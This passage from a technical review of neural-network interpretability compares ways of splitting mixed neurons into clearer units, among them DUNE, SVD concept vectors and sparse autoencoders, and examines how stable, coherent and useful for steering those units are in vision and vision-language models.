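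In DINOv2, using one margin for all neurons gave coherence scores between 61.9 and 64.5 for every value up to 0.95, but only 50.1 for a margin of 1. The automatic choice scored 62.7, slightly below a fixed margin of 0.2. Its simulation score was 28.6, slightly above the best fixed margin's 27.9. The exact margin seems to matter little as long as it allows some sharing.

### Relative activations in ResNet-50

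Hesse and colleagues applied their method to all neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that their test marked as mixed, though they don't say how many this was. They built the subunits from training images and measured them on ImageNet's separate validation images. They used only images in which the neuron accounted for more than 3% of the class score's attribution, because a relative activation means little when the concept is absent. The results are percentages of the original neuron's activation:

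| Images | First subunit | Second subunit | Residual | First + second − residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114 | −9 | 0 | 105 |
| Second class | −21 | 125 | 0 | 104 |

The paper's running text swaps the −9 and the −21. That would make the totals in the last column 93 and 116, so the table is more likely to be right.

On images the method had not used, each subunit responds strongly to its own class and not to the other, so the split works well for these neurons. There is much less leakage than in the three-input example, where the wrong subunit reached 60% or more. The residual contains the shared weights, so a residual near zero means the shared inputs add very little on balance. The negative values then come from the weights that only the wrong subunit has. On images of the first class, these weights lower the neuron's activation by about 9%. The first subunit doesn't contain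 them, which is one reason it exceeds 100%.

#### Why the totals exceed 100

If the three units reproduce the neuron exactly, each total should be 100. The paper describes the figures only as "mean relative activation", but an ordinary mean can't account for the difference. The total stays at 100 whether we average the percentages over images or divide one average activation by another, and rounding can shift it by at most 1.5 points. A median could produce such totals, as could an average that uses different images for different units.

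The deletion rule is another possible cause. It compares signed contributions, and a preceding neuron with a negative weight makes a negative contribution. Suppose the neuron in the example had a fourth input with a weight of −1, equally active for both concepts. Its average contribution would be −1 for each. With ρ = 0.5, the rule compares −0.5 with −1 in both directions. Since −0.5 is greater, the method deletes the weight from both subunits and from the residual too. An image of A with inputs (1, 0, 1, 1) would activate the original neuron at 4, but the activations of the three units would add up to 5.

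Losing negative weights this way would push the totals above 100, as in the table. It would also mean that the method, applied exactly as written, doesn't always preserve the network's function. This explanation is uncertain because the team's code may treat negative contributions differently. It also fits poorly with a residual of zero, because if very few positive weights are shared, few negative ones should be close enough for both comparisons to delete them. DUNE avoids the problem by comparing absolute values and assigning every weight in full.

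The feature visualisations are less cleanly separated than the averages. When Hesse and colleagues visualised the two halves of neuron 1660, which responds to both clocks and cauliflower, the image for the clock subunit still contained faint cauliflower patterns. They suspect this is because the two subunits still share some weights.

### Whether the subunits have clearer roles

Any division of a neuron's weights preserves the network's function if the parts add up to the original, so preserving it doesn't show that a split is meaningful. As a control, Bağcı and colleagues divided DINOv2's weights into random groups, producing about as many subunits as DUNE does. The random subunits scored 35.7 on coherence, almost the same as the original neurons' 36.2, while DUNE's subunits scored 64.9. On simulation, the original neurons scored 10.5, the random subunits 13.4 and DUNE's 34.1. The gain therefore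 comes from how DUNE divides the weights rather than from having more units.

The team also split neurons in other networks, including a vision transformer trained as an ImageNet classifier and ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network in the study:

| Network | Coherence before | Coherence after | Simulation before | Simulation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 36.2 | 64.9 | 10.5 | 34.1 |
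| Transformer classifier | 36.4 | 71.1 | 11.3 | 42.9 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 9.9 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 18.5 |

Both scores rise substantially for the two transformers. In ConvNeXt V2, a subunit's top images are more alike than a whole neuron's, but a single named concept predicts the subunit's activations no better than it predicts the whole neuron's. One convolutional network is not enough for a general conclusion, but the result suggests caution in applying the transformer results to networks such as ResNet-50. The simulation score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so even a score of 42.9 leaves most of the variation in a subunit's activation unexplained.

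The number of subunits DUNE finds depends on the number of activations and the minimum cluster size, so it isn't a count of a neuron's roles either. Clustering the 60,000 strongest activations of each DINOv2 neuron gave about four subunits per neuron on average. Using 400,000 activations gave eight, and reducing the minimum cluster size from 1,000 to 750 raised this to more than eleven. The extra activations may reveal weaker roles, or HDBSCAN may be dividing the same roles more finely.

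It isn't known how DUNE compares with the earlier methods for single neurons. Bağcı and colleagues list the properties of concept vectors, PURE and the residual method in a table, but they didn't run any of the three. Their closest test compares DUNE with activation clusters. They computed these clusters from far more activations per neuron than O'Mahony and colleagues used for their 2023 concept vectors, so the test can't show how those vectors would have scored.

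### Repeatability and cost

Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE three times on the same DINOv2 data and compared the resulting subunits. They matched each subunit with the most similar one from the same neuron in another run, using no subunit twice, and averaged the cosine similarities. They lowered a neuron's score if two runs found different numbers of subunits for it. For example, a similarity of 0.90 dropped to about 0.73 when one run found five subunits and the other six. The average was 91.66%, with a standard deviation of 3.85 points. The best sparse autoencoder scored 86.85%.

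This shows that the clustering gives similar results when repeated on identical data. DUNE has no random starting point, and the remaining variation comes from small numerical differences when the clustering runs on a graphics processor. The test doesn't measure whether a different sample of images gives the same subunits, which would probably matter more to a user. The score may also be inflated because subunits of one neuron share weights. If the team compared those weights, even the mismatched pair (2, 0, 1.5) and (0, 1, 1.5) would have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

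After the split, DUNE makes the network take only 17% longer to run (436 milliseconds instead of 374 for a batch of 256 images) and use 15% more memory. The split itself takes much longer. Splitting one DINOv2 layer of 768 neurons took 26 to 30 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly two minutes per neuron. Bağcı and colleagues processed the neurons one after another and describe their code as unoptimised, so the time could fall. Someone interested in only a few neurons could also split just those.

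### Whether earlier vectors allow feature visualisation

Bağcı and colleagues argue that researchers can't apply feature visualisation or steering directly to concept vectors or to PURE's virtual neurons. They are wrong about feature visualisation for concept vectors. In their original paper, O'Mahony and colleagues generated images for both vectors of neuron 35, the apples-and-sports neuron. Feature visualisation can use any number that an optimiser can increase by changing the pixels, including the projection onto a concept vector.

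The objection is stronger for PURE because its virtual neurons have no activation for an optimiser to increase. Dreyer and colleagues use "feature visualisations" to mean cropped images from the dataset, not images made by an optimiser.

Visualising a concept vector still differs from visualising a subunit. The apple vector represents the average activity of the whole layer on a group of apple images, so its optimised image can include things that neuron 35 ignores. This image is more useful for finding out how the layer represents apples. A subunit contains only weights that lead into the neuron, so its image shows what activates one part of neuron 35 and is more useful for finding out why the neuron responds to apples.

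A researcher can steer a model by subtracting a concept vector from a layer's activations, but this changes every neuron with a nonzero weight in the vector, whereas switching off a subunit changes only one neuron's output. O'Mahony and colleagues didn't test how well their vectors work for steering.

### Removing an object from a caption

Bağcı and colleagues tested steering on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They wanted the model to leave one object out of a caption but still describe the rest of the scene. To remove a cake, they first asked the model whether there was a cake in the image. They estimated how much each subunit added to the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" by multiplying the subunit's activation by the gradient. They then selected the subunits that accounted for a chosen share of the total positive contribution, set them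 to a new value, and had the model write its caption again.

The test covered 2,955 pairs of an image and an object, from 37 categories in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A language model judged whether the new caption still mentioned the target. To measure side effects, the team counted how many of the other COCO objects named in the original caption were still in the new one. They tried various shares and values for each kind of unit. These settings removed the target about equally often:

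| Units changed | Share of positive contribution | New value | Target removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 80% | 0 | 54% | 67% |
| Original neurons | 100% | Minus half the maximum | 55% | 41% |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 20% | Minus half the maximum | 53% | 60% |

DUNE does much better than the original neurons, which suggests that its subunits separate some of what a whole neuron mixes. It beats the best sparse autoencoder by a much smaller margin. The intervention is still far from precise, because it fails to remove the target almost half the time and loses a third of the other objects. Little of this loss is measurement error, since the captions keep 97% of these objects without any intervention. Switching off all the subunits with a positive contribution removed 69% of the targets but kept only 56% of the other objects.

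The measure of side effects also doesn't count objects that the model adds. In one of the team's examples, the caption changes from describing a dog to describing a bird, and in another, from a train to a tractor on a gravel path. Both count as successful removals. These captions suggest that the model had lost the evidence for a particular object but still detected that something was there.

### What the subunits don't separate

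DUNE works for linear layers and for convolutions that process one location at a time, where each preceding neuron has a single weight. A larger convolution has several weights for each preceding neuron, one per location, and attention doesn't use a fixed set of weights to combine tokens. Bağcı and colleagues leave attention and other components to future work.

The subunits are also dense, meaning that most of them are at least slightly active on most inputs, and some of their activations are negative. This is because every shared weight contributes to several subunits and no activation function removes the small or negative values. A list of active subunits for an image would therefore be very long, and a reader would have to choose a cutoff for which activations are large enough to matter. When the team applied DUNE to a small language model, raising this cutoff from 1% to 25% of a subunit's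 maximum activation increased one interpretability score from 75.9 to 85.5. Negative activations are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the input contains evidence against the concept or only that the subunit has inherited weights unrelated to it.

Like PURE, DUNE can't separate two roles that share most of their inputs. The weights of those inputs count as shared, so the two subunits respond almost identically. If a shared input is itself a mixed neuron, a researcher could split it first, but would then have to connect the new subunits to the next layer separately, which the published method doesn't do.

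DUNE splits each neuron separately. If 50 neurons in a layer all respond to dogs among other things, the layer may end up with 50 dog subunits. None of them represents everything the layer detects about dogs, so someone who wants to know how dogs affected a prediction has to find and combine them all. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing subunits whose activations are strongly correlated, but the remaining ones would no longer add up exactly to the original neurons.

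## Finding directions for a whole layer at once

Like DUNE, clustering top images can find the same concept repeatedly, producing a separate dog vector for each neuron that has dogs among its top images. The alternative is to look for one list of directions that describes all the activation vectors in a layer, without starting from any particular neuron.

Finding directions for a whole layer at once is also better when a concept is spread over several neurons, as cars seem to be in one layer of InceptionV1. If cars activate each of those neurons only moderately, they may not appear among any neuron's top images, even though the layer as a whole represents them clearly. For a question about one particular neuron, the single-neuron methods are usually simpler and require less computation.

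### Singular value decomposition

The researchers who clustered top images also developed a method for whole layers. Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, again used Inception V3 and pooled activation vectors. They place the vectors of all N images side by side in a table Φ, with one row for each neuron, and apply singular value decomposition, which writes the table as

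Φ = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of U are the singular vectors, which are directions at right angles to one another. The activation vectors have their largest total squared projection along the first singular vector. Each later singular vector has the largest total among the directions at right angles to all earlier ones. Σ gives the sizes of these projections, and V gives their distribution over the images.

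Activations can vary a lot along a direction that has no effect on the prediction, so the next step ranks the singular vectors by their relevance to a class. For one image, the relevance of singular vector u is

(u · φ)(u · g),

where φ is the activation vector and g is the gradient of the class score with respect to it. The product is large if the image has a large projection onto u and a small move along u would change the score. The team averages the relevance over the images of the class, subtracts the average for all other images, and divides by the standard deviation among those other images. A vector that matters equally to every class therefore ranks low.

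For convolutional layers, the paper instead multiplies activations by gradients neuron by neuron before projecting the result onto u, which isn't equivalent to the product above. Singular value decomposition doesn't determine the sign of u. Reversing u leaves the product above unchanged but flips the sign of the convolutional version, so an important direction could end up at the bottom of the ranking unless the team's code corrects for this.

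The last step applies O'Mahony and colleagues' clustering to the images with the largest projections onto each high-ranking singular vector. It is needed because singular vectors can also mix concepts. The vector for the class "police van" responded to vehicle parts and police markings but also to dogs' chests, and clustering separated it into one vector for the markings and one for dog fur. Another singular vector combined babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

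A small example shows how such mixtures arise. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two concepts, A and B, are equally common. Every image of A produces activations of (1, 0), and every image of B produces (0.6, 0.8). The singular vectors are then about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89). Images of A and B have the same projection onto the first vector, 0.89, so it doesn't distinguish them. Their projections onto the second are 0.45 for A and −0.45 for B, so this vector represents the difference between the concepts. Neither vector matches A or B, because singular vectors must be at right angles to each other and the activations for A and B aren't.

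#### Removing the selected directions

To test whether the concept vectors matter to the network, Graziani and colleagues removed them and measured the loss of accuracy. They removed a concept by zeroing the weights that correspond to the largest entries of its vector. For the class "lionfish", they zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights. As a control, they zeroed random weights.

| Images | Unchanged network | Five concepts removed | Random weights removed |
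|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 92.0% | 78.5% | 89.0% |
| Validation | 76.2% | 67.6% | 73.4% |

Removing the concepts lowered validation accuracy about three times as much as removing random weights (8.6 points versus 2.8), so the vectors point to parts of the layer that the network relies on. But the procedure removes whole neurons, including any other roles they have, so it can't show that the directions are better units than the neurons. A stronger control would remove the neurons with the highest individual relevance.

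The team also ran the clustering step on all neurons and all singular vectors in Mixed_7b. Most singular vectors had only one cluster, while many neurons had at least two. This suggests that singular vectors are less mixed to begin with, although the counts depend on the distance threshold.

### Matrix factorisation

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe several ways of finding directions as versions of one problem. Let A be a table with one activation vector per row. The aim is to find a table of directions D and a table of codes Z that minimise

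‖A − ZDᵀ‖²,

the total squared error of the reconstruction. Each row of Z is the code for one activation vector, and it lists how much of each direction that vector contains. The methods differ in what they allow Z and D to be:

| Method | Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each code selects exactly one direction | Every activation vector belongs to one cluster |
| Principal component analysis | Directions are at right angles | There can't be more directions than neurons |
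| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Codes and directions have no negative entries | Directions can add up but never cancel out |
| Semi-NMF | Codes have no negative entries | The method also works for layers with negative activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the codes, which have few nonzero entries | There can be many more directions than neurons |

Principal component analysis is singular value decomposition applied after subtracting the average activation vector. K-means is too restrictive for a whole layer because it has to treat an image of a dog in a car as either a dog or a car. The other methods can describe the image as a sum of both.

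### What sparsity adds

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful directions. In the two-neuron example, the singular vectors and the concept directions both reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, but they produce different codes. With the singular vectors, an image of A has the code (0.89, 0.45) and an image of B has (0.89, −0.45). With the concept directions, the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rule that allows only one nonzero entry per code would exclude the singular vectors and keep the concept directions.

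Sparsity also allows more directions than neurons. Suppose the same layer represents a third concept, C, as (0, 1). Three directions in two dimensions can't all be at right angles to each other, but as long as each image shows only one concept, a code with a single nonzero entry identifies it. The code can be wrong when concepts appear together. An image with A at strength 0.6 and C at strength 0.8 also produces (0.6, 0.8), and the sparsest code describes it as B.

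These codes can separate the roles of a single neuron as well. Apart from the reconstruction error and any constant term, the activation of neuron k is

aₖ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼₖ,

where zⱼ is the code entry for direction j and dⱼₖ is that direction's entry for neuron k. In the example, the first neuron has an activation of 1 for A and 0.6 for B, and the code shows which concept produced it. A researcher can therefore find the directions once for the whole layer and then look up the terms that contribute to any mixed neuron.

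#### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder computes the code of an activation vector a in one step and uses the code to reconstruct the vector:

z = σ(W(a − b)), â = Dz + b,

where W and D are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset and σ is an activation function. The columns of D are the directions. In the simplest version, σ is a ReLU, and training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|.

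The second term penalises activity in the code, and λ sets its strength. In the two-neuron example, it totals 1 for the concept directions and 1.34 for the singular vectors, so it favours the concept directions. A TopK autoencoder doesn't need the penalty, because it sets all but the K largest entries of the code to zero. A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation vector several times, first from a small group of units and then from larger groups that include those units.

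Sparse autoencoders are practical for very large datasets because they compute the code in one step, whereas Semi-NMF has to search for the best code for every new image. Fel and colleagues trained for 50 passes through ImageNet, each with more than 250 million DINOv2 tokens, and found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the factorisation methods at the same sparsity. Matching pursuit autoencoders are somewhat slower because they choose directions one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction.

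The single step also limits what an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't isolate a concept that no flat boundary separates from the rest. A TopK autoencoder can sometimes isolate such a concept because whether a unit is active depends on how its value compares with those of the other units. But it allows the same number of active units for every input, so it is poorly suited to layers where some concepts need one direction and others need several. Two autoencoders with equally good reconstructions may therefore find different concepts.

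### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the image encoder of CLIP. They scored each unit by the average similarity of pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. In each of the five layers they studied, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best unit of a BatchTopK autoencoder, a variant of TopK, scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with as many units as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 with 64 times as many.

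The improvement is real, since it appears even without extra units, but the figures exaggerate it. They cover only the best unit in each case, and the best of a larger number of units tends to score higher. The scoring also favours sparse units, because the team rescaled each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A neuron with both positive and negative activations then has a value near the middle for most images, so almost every pair of images counts towards its score. The score therefore approaches the similarity of unrelated images, even if the neuron's top images all show koalas. An autoencoder unit that is inactive on most images doesn't have this problem. Most of the activation vectors also came from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect clean neurons there.

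Pach and colleagues also inserted an autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's image encoder. Setting one unit to a fixed value for every image token could add its concept to the model's answer or suppress it, without changing the language model. This shows that at least some of the directions affect later processing, which can't be concluded only from the similarity of the images that activate a unit most strongly.

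### Directions that change between runs

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights and can end in many different solutions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the starting weights matter by training autoencoders on the same language-model activations with different random seeds. They paired the units of two runs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

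In Pythia 160M, a small language model, only 42% of about 33,000 units were shared. In the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 units were shared. Training longer increased the overlap, and adding units reduced it. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a run had no match in any other run.

Units without a match were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, though its cosine similarity with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A concept missing from one autoencoder may therefore still be present in the layer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the units usefully divide up the activations but are not a complete list of the features a model uses.

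Vision models have the same problem. Fel and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.54 between the matched directions of TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2. They interpreted this as roughly half the concepts reappearing in a new run, but the average would be the same if every direction had rotated by 57 degrees. Paulo and Belrose's count of shared units is more informative because it distinguishes these cases.

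#### Anchoring the directions to the data

Fel and colleagues propose the archetypal sparse autoencoder, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with no negative weights. Averaging over all vectors would take too much computation, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. A relaxed version allows small deviations:

D = WC + Λ,

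where each row of D is now a direction, C contains the cluster centres, each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a correction of limited size. O'Mahony and colleagues' concept vectors are also averages of activation vectors, but they give equal weight to the images in one cluster, while the archetypal autoencoder learns its weights by reconstructing the whole layer.

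On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and reconstructed almost as much of the variance (89.3% instead of 89.5%). Semi-NMF was equally stable but reconstructed only 67.4%. On ResNet-50, the team measured how closely the directions match the classifier's class weights. With 512 directions, the average best match was 0.23 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version.

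Some of the added stability may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, W begins as an identity matrix and Λ as zero, so each direction starts at the cluster centre with the same index. If all runs used the same cluster centres, they also started with the same directions, unlike the runs of the ordinary autoencoders. Training a TopK autoencoder from those centres without restricting its directions would show how much the restriction itself contributes to the stability.

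#### Replies to the instability results

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistent directions are achievable. In theory, any two perfect solutions contain the same directions, apart from order and scale, if every activation vector is an exact combination of at most k directions, different sparse codes always produce different vectors, and the data are varied enough. In a test with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, versus 0.63 for an ordinary autoencoder. On language-model activations, TopK reached an average cosine of 0.80 between runs.

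The theorem gives little assurance about real networks, because autoencoders don't reconstruct real activations perfectly. The average of 0.80 is also consistent with the low counts of shared units. If 60% of the units matched at 0.95 and the other 40% at 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but that 40% would fall below Paulo and Belrose's cutoff.

Studies disagree on which type of autoencoder is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more consistent than TopK ones. Fel and colleagues found the same on DINOv2, with scores of 0.71 for ReLU and 0.54 for TopK, but Bağcı and colleagues found the opposite, with 13% for an ordinary autoencoder and 81% for TopK. Both vision teams used DINOv2 models, so the difference between their results probably comes from the layer, the number of units or the training. Neither result supports a general rule about which type is more stable.

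A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), examined what the unstable units do by training 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most units reappeared either almost always or almost never. Units that almost never reappeared were active at 0.18% of text positions, compared with 0.44% for stable units. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable units did, even when the team removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

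The unstable units also occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run. Different runs may recover the same region but describe it with different axes, as in Shi and colleagues' example of rotated features, where two sets of axes describe the same plane equally well. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the region has an effective size of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and even two random regions of that size would overlap considerably.

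As a practical remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues collected the units from several training runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. This method requires several training runs, but it gives researchers a reason to trust each direction they keep.

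### A comparison on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with eleven alternatives on the final layer of the base-size model, DINOv2-B/14. The autoencoders and semi-NMF had eight directions for each of the 768 neurons. Accuracy is the model's classification accuracy when the reconstructed activations replace the originals, and reconstruction is the percentage of variance recovered.

| Method | Coherence | Simulation | Accuracy | Reconstruction |
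|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3 | 57.2 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3 | 100 |

DUNE's advantage in accuracy and reconstruction follows from how it divides the weights. On simulation, it leads the archetypal autoencoder by only about one point, roughly as much as DUNE's score varied between samples of the data. Its lead on coherence is larger, but that score measures similarity in DINOv2's activation space, so people might not find the images equally coherent.

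The comparison comes from the DUNE paper itself, and autoencoder results depend on how well the autoencoders are trained. The ordinary ReLU autoencoder scored only 19.3 on coherence, well below the original neurons, and reconstructed 47.8% of the variance. Fel and colleagues' version reconstructed 83.9% on DINOv2. The settings differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that better training might have improved at least this baseline.

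When three vision-language models compared sheets of top images, semi-NMF came first, winning 78% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 67%, matching pursuit 57% and the archetypal autoencoder 56%. By CLIP similarity, however, semi-NMF's top images were less alike than those of the original neurons (55.9 against 59.9). This may be because the judges were told to accept a shared colour, texture or shape as a single concept, while CLIP tends to group images by the objects in them. Semi-NMF also did worse on a vision transformer trained with class labels, where it won only 47% of its comparisons and DUNE came first with 79%.

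None of these measures penalises duplicates, because each one either averages over units or compares individual units. If DUNE produces 50 coherent dog subunits, all 50 improve its scores. Someone who needs the layer's exact activations has good reason to prefer DUNE. An archetypal or matching pursuit autoencoder may be more useful, despite its lower scores, to someone who wants a single vector that represents dogs across the whole layer. It would be better to check first that the vector reappears in a second run.

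## Checking that a vector stands for one concept

A direction that reappears in a second run is reproducible, but it may still represent two concepts, or only part of one. If a researcher names a vector "dog", the name implies several things, and each needs its own test. The images with the largest projections onto the vector should all show dogs. Images of dogs of every breed should have large projections, since otherwise the vector may represent only huskies, for example. Images with moderate projections should also contain dogs, perhaps small or half-hidden ones. Removing the vector from the activations should make the network worse at recognising dogs without changing much else.

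Most of the evidence so far concerns the images that activate a vector most strongly, and a vector can pass that test but fail the other three. How strict the tests should be depends on the method. A direction for a whole layer should respond to dogs wherever they occur, but a subunit of one neuron can respond only to dogs that activate that neuron.

### Experiments with people

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares single neurons with directions in an experiment with 481 people recruited online. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or direction, nine that activate it weakly, and two new images between them. They chose which new image belonged with the strongly activating ones, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, all with neurons or all with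 directions.

The team tested 80 neurons from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG16, an older convolutional classifier, and matched each neuron with one direction. To find a neuron's direction, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations on those images with ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The comparison is therefore directly relevant to methods that start from the images that activate a neuron most.

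The first experiment had a flaw that also affects earlier studies with this task. If all the strong images show fish and all the weak ones show monkeys, participants can pick the new image of a fish without knowing which visual pattern the neuron detects. In the second experiment, the team therefore chose weak images from the same classes as the strong ones or from related classes. The third experiment repeated the second with VGG16.

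| Network | Weak images matched by class | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did better than neurons in all three comparisons, and each difference is statistically significant. The percentages understate the gap because half of all guesses are correct. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, 76.2% correct means that they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means about 70%. Results for directions also improved with depth in both networks, while results for neurons showed no reliable trend.

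This experiment is much better evidence than the 2023 study with eight participants, which had no baseline of unsplit neurons. But the experiment tested only one of the ten directions for each neuron, the one that dominates the top images. If a neuron responds mainly to apples and sometimes to sports, a clear apple direction is enough for a good result, even if the sports direction mixes several concepts. Many of the test images probably also came from the 300 images used to determine the directions. Colin and colleagues inspected the trials and judged that matching the classes only partly solved the problem with fish and monkeys.

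Like the 2023 study, this one does not use the unsplit average of a neuron's top images as a baseline, so some of the advantage may come from using more neurons rather than from separating their roles.

Participants did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16 when they saw neurons, but better on ResNet-50 when they saw directions (85.1% against 81.5%). Colin and colleagues think ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its directions are spread over more neurons. This explanation is uncertain, because a simple rotation of the features would also spread the directions over more neurons. The result still shows that comparing networks by their neurons can hide a difference between them.

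### Automatic scores for the strongest images

People can't judge thousands of vectors, so researchers use automatic scores. A common one is the average similarity of a unit's top images. Bağcı and colleagues use the top 100. For image i, let eᵢ be the layer's activation vector at the location where the unit is most active, scaled to length 1, and let wᵢ be the unit's activation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The coherence score is

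C = (‖Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ‖² − Σᵢ wᵢ²) / ((Σᵢ wᵢ)² − Σᵢ wᵢ²).

This is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations.

For example, suppose a unit has three top images, two of dogs with the vector (1, 0) and one of a violin with the vector (0, 1). If all three have a weight of 1, the score is (5 − 3) / (9 − 3), or 0.33, because only one of the three pairs matches. If the violin's weight is 0.2, the score rises to (4.04 − 2.04) / (4.84 − 2.04), or 0.71. The unit still responds to violins, but the score now mostly reflects the dogs. A unit can therefore have a high coherence score and still have a second role at moderate activations.

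The same team's three vision-language judges each compared pairs of sheets, with each sheet showing nine top images from one of two methods. The team drew 50 units per method, showed every pair twice, swapping the positions the second time, and used the majority verdict. With twelve methods and three samples of the data, there were 19,800 comparisons per judge.

Swapping the positions guards against a preference for the left or right sheet. The judges don't always see the images correctly, though. In a published example, all three preferred a sheet of dogs to a mixed one, but they described what seems to be the same picture on the mixed sheet as three different things: a roof, solar thermal tubes and bamboo. The mistake didn't affect their choice there, but it could when both sheets are fairly coherent. A method's percentage of wins also depends on which other methods are in the comparison.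 And nine images are a tiny part of the 50,000 the team selected them from.

### Predicting activations from a description

How much the remaining images matter is a question that Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tried to answer in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image in ImageNet's validation set. (The loss is a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.) They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activate it most:

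| Images included | Average over all layers | Last stage of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about eight times as much as an average image, so starting with them is reasonable. But a name based only on them describes inputs that account for less than a fiftieth of what the neuron does.

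Neuron 136, in the last stage, has its highest activations for snow and skiing and lower ones for dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the images with the highest activations miss the dogs. The images for neuron 140 also change with the strength of activation, but from one type of bird to another, so it mostly has a single role. Oikarinen and Weng also cite earlier experiments in which people could often make sense of the very highest activations but quickly had trouble when the images covered more of the activation range.

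#### The simulation score

Their simulation score covers the whole range by testing how well a description of a neuron predicts its activations on new images. The description is a list of concepts with weights, such as 2 × snow + 1 × dog. A separate model, the simulator, estimates the probability P(c | x) that concept c is present in image x. The predicted activation is

s(x) = Σ_c w_c P(c | x),

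where w_c is the weight of concept c, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The team used 70% of the validation images to fit the descriptions, 10% to tune them, and the remaining 10,000 images for the score.

As an example, take ten test images of which one shows snow, four show dogs and five show other things. Suppose the simulator recognises everything correctly. A mixed neuron like number 136 might have the activations in the first column of numbers, and a good split might produce two vectors with the projections in the other two:

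| | Mixed neuron | Snow vector | Dog vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the snow image | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Value on each dog image | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Value on other images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for "snow" | 0.70 | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Score for "dog" | 0.49 | −0.07 | 0.99 |

The neuron's top image shows only snow. The description "snow" scores fairly high, at 0.70, even though it leaves out four of the five images that activate the neuron. The description 2 × snow + 1 × dog would score 1. After the split, one concept is enough to describe each vector, and the other concept predicts it no better than chance. A researcher should look for this pattern, because a high score for one description doesn't rule out a second role.

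Real scores are much lower. For the neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, labels from Network Dissection scored 0.12 on average, and labels from a newer method that uses CLIP scored 0.19. The best weighted descriptions, which can contain up to ten concepts, scored 0.38. Some of the improvement probably comes from describing several roles. But several words may also describe one role better than a single word can, as with the birds of neuron 140. We therefore can't count a neuron's roles by counting the concepts in its description.

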